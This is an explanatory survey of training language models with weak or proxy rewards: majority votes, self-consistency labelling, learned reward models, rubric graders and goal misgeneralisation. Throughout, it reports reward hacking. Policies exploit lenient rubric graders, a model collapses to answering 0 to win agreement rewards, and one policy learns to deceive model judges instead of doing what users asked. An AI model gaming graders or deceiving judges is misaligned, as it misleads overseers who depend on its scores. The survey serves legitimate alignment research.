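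### Rewards from a majority vote

GRPO, the algorithm that compares answers within a group, normally needs a known solution to score them against. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces that solution with the model's own most common answer. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and those that match the most common final answer score 1, while the rest score 0.

They applied this to the questions from several tests, without the answers, and then measured accuracy on the same questions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On a test of graduate-level science, its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

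Some of this improvement comes from training the model to give its most common answer more often. Suppose that on 60 out of 100 questions, a model's most common answer is right and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, but a wrong answer is more common. Its average accuracy is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 60%. But if the most common answer is right on only 30 of the questions, the same training lowers its accuracy from 36% to 30%.

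*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) finds that all methods that reward a model's own agreement or confidence tend to strengthen its initial preferences. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when the reward is based on majority votes, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

The gains in *TTRL* were larger than this calculation allows. After training, the model's single answers were right more often than the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues point out that the labels change as the model improves. What the model learns from one question can improve its vote on another.

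They also argue that a wrong label does less harm than one might expect. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label either. However, a high share of correct rewards doesn't guarantee a useful update. Suppose the right answer is 7, and out of 64 answers, ten say 12, four say 7, and the other 50 are scattered among other wrong numbers. The label is 12, and 50 of the 64 rewards are correct. But GRPO gives each answer of 12 an advantage of about +2.3 and each answer of 7 an advantage of −0.43, the same as the scattered answers, so training makes the model worse on this question.

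### When everyone agrees on zero

A model can get a perfect score for agreement by giving the same final answer to every question, just as a constant value function satisfies the Bellman equation when there are no rewards or discounting. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that learned to do this. After 846 training steps on science questions, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, but gave 0 as its final answer to both questions. It received full marks because all its attempts agreed.

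The training reward doesn't fall when the model's accuracy collapses. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model's reward for agreeing with itself suddenly rose at about the same time as its accuracy on separate test questions collapsed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after a similar collapse in mathematics, performance on programming and general knowledge stayed about the same. That model may have kept most of its abilities and learned only to write the wrong thing in the answer box.

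He and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell with every method of this kind they tested. How soon it fell depended mainly on the starting model, not the details of the method. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) cites the possible reason that the model uses the same parameters for every question, so when there are many questions, changes made for one can affect the others.

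Researchers have tried several safeguards. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes methods that check whether answers agree across rewordings of a question, or that use labels from a slowly changing copy of the model. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, so that training can intervene before a wrong answer takes over. These methods can delay or prevent a collapse, but the rewards still come from the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds evidence from a separate tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer.

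### Labels that predict each other

A model can also use consistency to label examples as true or false. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels with a high score on

α × (how well the labels predict each other) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. To measure the first part, the method hides each label in turn and asks how likely the model thinks it is, given all the others. A contradiction might be labelling two different answers to the same mathematics question as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds more one at a time and can revise earlier ones. The model then trains on the result.

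For example, suppose the model has to label the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. Labelling the two original claims true and their reverses false avoids contradictions, but so does the opposite labelling. The model prefers the first because it has already learned what people mean by "harmless".

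Wen and colleagues compared ICM with an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks inside the network for a signal that satisfies logical consistency alone:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per example) |

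They also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

The third task in the table needed the contradiction check, because without it the search nearly always gave every example the same label. ICM also can't discover a preference the model has no reason to expect. When the researchers decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, but didn't tell the model, ICM did no better than chance.

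A more serious problem is that the model may find a consistent pattern other than the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods on political statements. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, the labels from almost all the methods matched political leaning better than truth. Both patterns were in the data, and political leaning was easier to find.

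*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that this kind of training works when the original model closely approximates the process that generated the data. It calls the whole procedure semi-supervised because the model has already learned from earlier data, even if the last stage uses no labels.

### Training on coin tosses

An improvement after training on majority votes doesn't prove that the votes caused it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the change in its accuracy on MATH-500:

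| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the original model | 27.1 |
| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Majority-vote rewards did only 5.7 points better than coin-toss rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models improved little with coin-toss rewards, and some got worse.

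With the basic policy gradient, a reward unrelated to the answer makes no change on average. But Shao and colleagues say GRPO's cap on changes within a batch can strengthen habits the model already has, such as writing Python code to work through a problem even though it can't run the code. With random and other spurious rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If those accuracies had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have added only about 11.5 points (0.35 × 32.9), so something else must have contributed to the 21.4-point gain.

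One possibility is that the model had seen the test questions before. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It also cites work that found gains in other model families and argued that the effect of the cap is too small to explain them. The question is still open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the response to random rewards can change even during a single model's training. Early versions of an OLMo model barely improved with any reward, while some runs from a later stage reached high accuracy with random rewards.

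The results for majority voting also conflict. Shao and colleagues found that *TTRL*'s method often gave no improvement outside the Qwen family, while Zuo and colleagues reported that a Llama model improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The evidence would be stronger if each experiment included random rewards, several model families and new questions. In a useful control, Wen and colleagues put labelled examples in the models' prompts, using either ICM's labels or labels that were just as accurate overall but had their errors placed at random. The models did substantially worse with the randomly placed errors, so ICM's success didn't depend only on how many labels were right.

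### When a consistent answer is the right one

Consistency conditions only compare a learner's answers with each other, so learning the correct target also requires outside information. Temporal-difference learning gets this information from observed rewards, and iterated amplification gets it from base cases. The conditions must also link every answer to this information and allow only one solution. A majority vote adds no such information, so its success depends on what the starting model has already learned.

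Even when only one function satisfies all the conditions, a trainer may be unable to detect that a model has learned a different one. Suppose a model counts the primes in any range below 2^80, and its only mistake is to treat one composite number, k, as prime. Its count is one too high for every range that contains k, so the count for each range still equals the sum of the counts for its two halves. The only condition it violates is the base case for k. A trainer who tests a trillion numbers at random has less than a one in a trillion chance of picking k. The mistake hardly affects an approximate count, but it makes the model wrong about whether the total is odd or even.

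For the primes below 2^(2^100), the base cases can't be computed in practice either. Most numbers in that range have about 4 × 10^29 digits, so no computer could store a typical one, let alone test whether it is prime. The consistency conditions and base cases determine the count exactly, but they don't give a learner a practical way to find its last digit.

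## What happens when a learned grader stands in for the goal?

Nobody can write down equations for a good letter of condolence, good medical advice or a sound research plan. People can judge these things, but they don't have time to read every attempt in training. The usual solution is to collect human judgements of far fewer attempts and train a model to predict the rest. Ten thousand comparisons between two letters, at ten minutes each, take about 1,700 hours. The model trained on them can then grade as many letters as training requires.

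This kind of grader is called a *reward model*, and its score is a proxy for the goal. Unlike a majority vote among a model's own answers, a reward model adds outside information, but mostly about answers similar to those that people compared. Training then favors the answers with the highest scores, which may be unlike anything a person has read.

### From choices to scores

Readers usually choose the better of two answers instead of giving marks, since one reader's 7 may be another's 5. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these choices into scores. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, the probability that a reader prefers A is

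P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the readers' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose it gives letter A a score of 0 and letter B a score of 1, which implies a 27% chance that a reader picks A. If the reader picks A, the update pushes A's score up and B's score down. The strength of the push is 0.73, the probability the model gave to B. If the model had already given A a 95% chance, the strength would be only 0.05.

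The scores leave out some of what readers think. If 60% of readers choose A over B, A's score should be 0.41 higher than B's, whether all the readers are unsure or those 60% strongly prefer A. And if most readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit all three results.

The policy then trains against these scores. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the usual reward for an answer y to a request x as

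R(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy before this training. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. If training has raised an answer's probability from 1% to 10%, the penalty for giving that answer is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved.

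The best policy for this reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two answers start equally likely and have scores of 1 and 0. The higher-scoring answer ends up with a probability of 73% when β = 1 and more than 99.99% when β = 0.1. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the kinds of answers that people compared, where the grader should be most reliable.

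### Why high scores can be misleading

Suppose the score is the sum of an answer's true quality and the grader's error. The two are independent and follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case becomes

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

If quality and error each have a variance of 1, an answer with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are expected error. If the error has a variance of 3 instead, the expected quality is only 1.

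The simplest way to optimise against a grader is *best-of-n*, generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As the grader's error variance increases, the chosen answer's average score rises but its average quality falls. With n = 1,000 and a perfect grader, the average quality is about 3.2. With an error variance of 1, the average score is about 4.6 and the average quality is about 2.3. With an error variance of 3, they are about 6.5 and 1.6.

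Even so, quality keeps rising with the score in this model, so further optimisation never does harm. It can do harm if the size of the errors depends on quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a grader whose scores are higher on average for right answers but vary more for wrong ones. Choosing the best of a few answers then helps, because a typical right answer beats a typical wrong one. Choosing the best of very many hurts, because the most extreme scores belong to wrong answers. If right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones have μ_w and σ_w, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

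n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

Suppose the scores of right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of wrong answers have a mean of 0. The formula gives about 3,000 answers if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, but only about 7 if it is 1.5. These estimates are rough, especially for small n, but they show how much the safe amount of optimisation depends on the grader's behaviour at extreme scores.

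### When the errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose quality still follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, but the chance of an error above t is 1/t² for every t above 1. An error above 20 then has a 1 in 400 chance, while a quality above 20 has a chance of less than 1 in 10^88. An answer that scores 20 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary answer with a huge error. Expected quality falls from about 0.31 at a score of 10 to 0.15 at 20 and 0.03 at 100.

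Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold for keeping answers rises, the average quality of the kept answers eventually falls back to the average for all answers. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept answers grows without limit.

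A penalty for drift doesn't prevent this failure. Suppose a policy behaves as it did before training, except that one time in a thousand it gives an answer that the grader overrates by more than a million. In our example, such answers had a probability of one in 10^12 before training. The change adds at least 1,000 to the average score without making the answers any better. The penalty is still small, because the KL divergence is only about 0.02, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers.

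Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, but they don't show that training would find them. The scores they sampled from two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. They also note that, in practice, errors probably depend on quality, so even a light tail doesn't guarantee a good result. Capping the reward rules out this particular failure, and the choice of method can too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe version for a broad class of scores, because the highest score grows only as a power of log n.

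### How much optimisation can a grader support?

Measuring the damage requires knowing the true quality of many answers, which is difficult for these goals. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They trained smaller graders, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices and then optimised against those graders. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the small graders' scores kept rising.

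With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true gain followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the grader. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. They fitted it using up to 1,000 answers per request, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger graders and more comparisons improved the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the graders hardly did better than chance. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the second curve also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged those results.

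Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much a policy can gain from M comparisons, which involve at most 2M different answers. Their theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution, so the comparisons give no information about any other answer. The policy can then do no better than the best of the 2M answers, which is on average at most √(2 ln(2M)) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is about 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and about 5.2 for 300,000. The gain also can't exceed √(2K) standard deviations, where K is the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The useful amount of divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, and doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

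Real graders apply what they learn from one answer to others, so the theory might have been too pessimistic. To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and trained graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. They raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the best true gain at each size. For the smallest grader, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. The experiment only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the result still needs to be tested with actual policy training and human readers.

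### Rubrics as rewards

A single score doesn't show what the grader rewards. Much recent work instead uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question, and a language model checks the criteria one by one. This makes the proxy easier to inspect and correct.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a reference answer to a medical or scientific question and writes 7 to 20 criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. An answer that meets an essential criterion, misses an important one and avoids a pitfall gets (1 + 0.9) / (1 + 0.7 + 0.9), or 0.73. In another version, the grader reads the same criteria but gives one overall score.

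Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with GRPO. The version with an overall score usually did best. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training with a grader that had no criteria. A separate experiment compared several training signals on 1,000 of the conversations:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
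|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score without help | 23.9% |
| Overall score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Score using a model's criteria, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Score using people's criteria | 34.8% |
| Score using a model's criteria, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Just showing the grader a reference answer accounted for a large part of the improvement. Rubrics written without a reference answer did about as well.

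GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from learning the grader's mistakes. GPQA-Diamond gives more independent evidence because its multiple-choice science questions have known answers. The relative gain there was at most 7%.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one set of policies with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. They then had three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, check the policies' answers against the same rubrics.

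Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. GPT-4o-mini's typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement and giving credit for something the answer only implied. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

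The medical policy trained with the weak grader improved on HealthBench until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

### What a rubric leaves out

Even a perfect grader can't penalise a fault the rubric doesn't mention. Suppose the criteria for a letter of condolence are that it names the person who died, offers help and recalls a shared memory. A letter can meet all three criteria even if the writer invented the memory.

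Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem in the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The three judges preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

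About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the answers became longer and contained more false claims. The researchers didn't test whether changing the weights would prevent this, and they ran each configuration only once. The judges were also models, though they agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agreed with each other. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also measures exploitation by the gap between the training judge and a stronger one, warns that the stronger judge's scores aren't ground truth either.

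In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), models sometimes took a simpler shortcut, writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

The best human evidence for rubrics comes from research planning. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract research goals, and ten criteria for each goal, from published papers. The policy wrote a plan from the goal alone, and a frozen copy of the starting model graded the plan using the criteria. Early versions produced longer and longer plans, so the researchers added a strict length limit.

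Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred those from the trained model for 70% of goals. They also approved 84% of the criteria. Because people made these comparisons, the gain can't come only from errors that the grader shares with other models. For medicine and other fields, Goel and colleagues used models as judges and found relative improvements of 12% to 22%. Nobody carried out the plans, so even the experts were predicting which research would succeed.

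### Judges that reason before scoring

An ordinary reward model outputs a number directly. A *generative reward model* writes an assessment before it gives a score or a choice, so it can use more computation on difficult answers. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) trains one to write its own principles and critiques. Several studies found that reasoning makes judges more accurate on fixed tests, but a policy in training explores answers that those tests don't contain.

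In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges in actual training. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores, from 0 to 9, as the truth and trained smaller judges to predict them. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

On fixed answers, direct and reasoning judges were almost equally accurate. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters reached 87.8, or 89.7 with rubrics, and a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters reached 89.3. But every policy trained with a direct judge eventually received high scores from that judge while its scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither rubrics nor a penalty for drift prevented it.

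Policies trained with reasoning judges also kept earning higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 of one policy's outputs, they found that it had learned to deceive model judges instead of doing what users asked. This policy, based on a model with only 8 billion parameters, also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, ahead of several leading models. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, judged that benchmark. A higher score from a judge that wasn't used in training can therefore still come from errors it shares with the training judge.

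### Which remedies work?

The most direct remedy is to *refresh the grader* by collecting new judgements on the policy's current answers. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to give the judgements. In each round, they collected new comparisons, retrained the grader and trained the policy again. In the first round, the policy's true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that divergence.

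Retraining the grader on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original state each time was safest, because a policy that had already exploited a bad grader was hard to repair. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to large models, but the experiment supports the basic idea.

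A rubric can also be updated during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new criteria by comparing answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy, and reports improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several benchmarks. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* instead hides a random selection of criteria at each step, which makes any one rubric harder to exploit but can't add a missing criterion.

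An *ensemble*, a group of graders whose scores are combined, reduces only the errors that the graders don't share. Suppose each grader has an error variance of 3, of which 2 is its own and 1 is common to all. Averaging ten graders lowers the variance to 1.2, which raises the expected quality of an answer scored 4 from 1 to about 1.8. However many graders we add, the expected quality of that answer can't exceed 2.

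*Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human comparisons, found that ensembles of graders reduced exploitation but did not prevent several real cases of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a group of model judges on school mathematics, where the researchers knew the right answers. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but after long enough training it still rose while accuracy fell. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the graders from all rounds was not significantly better than using the newest one.

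Limiting optimisation helps if training stops near the peak of the true reward, but the grader's score doesn't show where that peak is. Gao and colleagues found that penalising drift from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping early. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a small exact model to show why no fixed limit suits every grader. With one grader, optimisation first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. With another, whose largest error was on an answer that was already common, the true reward fell from the start.

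Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They generate answers with the rubric in the policy's instructions, then measure how much less likely the policy would be to give those answers without the rubric. This gap in likelihood narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three judges scored the policy highest. The signal can't detect faults in the rubric.

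Such signals are easier to test when researchers know what the policy might exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a model judge known biases so that they can identify when a policy starts to exploit those biases.

*Human spot checks* are the only one of these remedies that directly compares the result with human judgement. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found a failure that two strong model judges had missed. But they did this after training, and none of the experiments above tests how well regular spot checks would prevent such failures.

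Which answers people check also matters. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 answers exploit the grader. A random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. If all 10 are among the 100 highest-scoring answers, checking those 100 would find every one, in a little over eight hours at five minutes each. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a related method for best-of-n, comparing the highest scores with known outcomes to decide how many answers to choose from.

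## Does training on checkable cases carry over to the rest?

Many goals are easy to score in some cases and impossible to score in others. The tomato owner can dig up a few plants and look at the roots, and a computer can count the primes below a billion. A trainer can score an agent on cases like these and hope that it does equally well on the rest, but good scores don't guarantee that it will.

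Suppose each of 1,020 possible outcomes either meets a goal or doesn't, and the trainer has scored 1,000 of them. There are 2^20 ways to label the other 20, so more than a million different goals fit all the scores.

Two goals that give the same scores to every attempt the agent makes in training produce exactly the same updates, because the policy gradient depends on the goal only through those scores. If the random choices are also the same, the resulting policy is the same. What that policy does in unscored cases depends on the network's structure, its starting parameters and its earlier training, and would be the same whichever of the two goals the trainer had in mind.

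Two goals can be impossible to tell apart even when their scores differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. When the cheese is there, every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese, so training in such a maze never discourages a mouse that ignores cheese and heads for the corner.

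### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a trainer tests the finished agent on 1,000 new cases drawn at random, and it passes them all. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The trainer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. In general, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

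The 0.3% limit only applies to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose all 1,000 tests came from dry summers, and one summer in 20 is wet. The controller might flood the bed in every wet summer, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%. A million more tests in dry summers would only lower that limit to about 5%.

When nobody can fully evaluate a goal, the test cases nearly always differ from the cases that can't be scored. The test includes only cases that someone can score, which leaves out those that are too large, too distant or too subtle.

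### Agents that learn the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

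They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes it from misspecification, in which the reward itself is wrong. In CoinRun, the agent got a reward if and only if it reached the coin, and it still learned the wrong goal. Tests with the coin at the right-hand end would not have revealed this, no matter how many were run.

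An agent can also learn to pursue a means to its goal as an end in itself. In another of the experiments, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were later plentiful, the agents usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though spare keys were worthless.

More varied training helps. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

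Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a few varied levels may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in 1,000, and scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so a training run that gets within 0.01 of the best average could produce that mouse. If the cheese is usually away from the corner after training, the mouse will usually fail.

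They propose training on the mazes where the agent's *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is largest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Because the mouse can see which maze it is in, a single policy could have zero regret in all of them. A policy whose largest regret is within 0.01 of that minimum therefore scores within 0.01 of the best possible in every maze, however common each kind is. In experiments, methods that approximate this were more reliable than ordinary training, though they still sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal.

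The proof assumes that trainers can put the agent in cases where the two goals differ and score it correctly. For the primes below 2^(2^100), those may be the cases that nobody can score.

Unscored cases can still be useful. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, reports that an agent learned to go for the coin after it continued learning in new levels without reward information. Moving the coin shows that it is distinct from the right-hand end of the level, but something other than the rewards in those levels has to make the agent prefer the coin.

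### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

It isn't obvious in advance which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape in that maze, but a later study of similar mazes found the opposite.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach either one coloured shape or two in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents mostly chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training had required them to. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, and these scores correctly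 predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the other pairs.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could greatly change an agent's preferences. Training a language model on a new objective therefore may not replace the old one.

Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it worked for kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. So it may be possible to predict what an agent will learn even when the scores don't determine the goal. The evidence so far comes from small mazes with coloured shapes.

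### Training on small instances

Suppose the goal is defined by a formula, such as one for the exact number of primes below N or one of Christiano and Leake's definitions of what a person would conclude after long reflection. A developer could train an agent on instances small enough to compute, build a planner that takes the formula as input, or describe the goal to a language model in words.

A computer can count the primes below any N up to many billions, but a pattern that holds for all of these N can fail for larger ones. The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes below N, is too high for every large N that anyone has checked by counting. An agent rewarded for correctly saying whether the estimate is too high in these cases would get full marks by always answering "yes". But in 1914, John Littlewood proved that the estimate is too low for infinitely many N.

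If a goal is defined by what a person would conclude after reflection, a small instance might be their opinion after an hour of thought. An agent could learn to predict these opinions well and still be wrong about what the same person would conclude after a century. Christiano's revised definition relies on more ordinary circumstances, which would make the difference between the small instances and the full one smaller.

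Language models trained on easy questions show mixed results on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions often answered hard questions about as well as models trained on hard ones. They add that easy data can be the better choice because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes.

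Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had done on them, divided each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, and trained on one group at a time. Transfer was best between neighbouring groups and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, training could leave a model worse than before.

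Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little to do with what was hard for the models. So trainers who choose cases that people can easily check may not know how much those cases differ from the ones they care about.

The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate supplied answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on planning problems that can be drawn as graphs. Training on graphs with at most 14 nodes and edges in total improved accuracy on larger graphs under almost every method, and GRPO helped most. Accuracy still fell as the graphs grew, and transferring a skill to a different way of writing the same problem was harder than transferring it to larger graphs.

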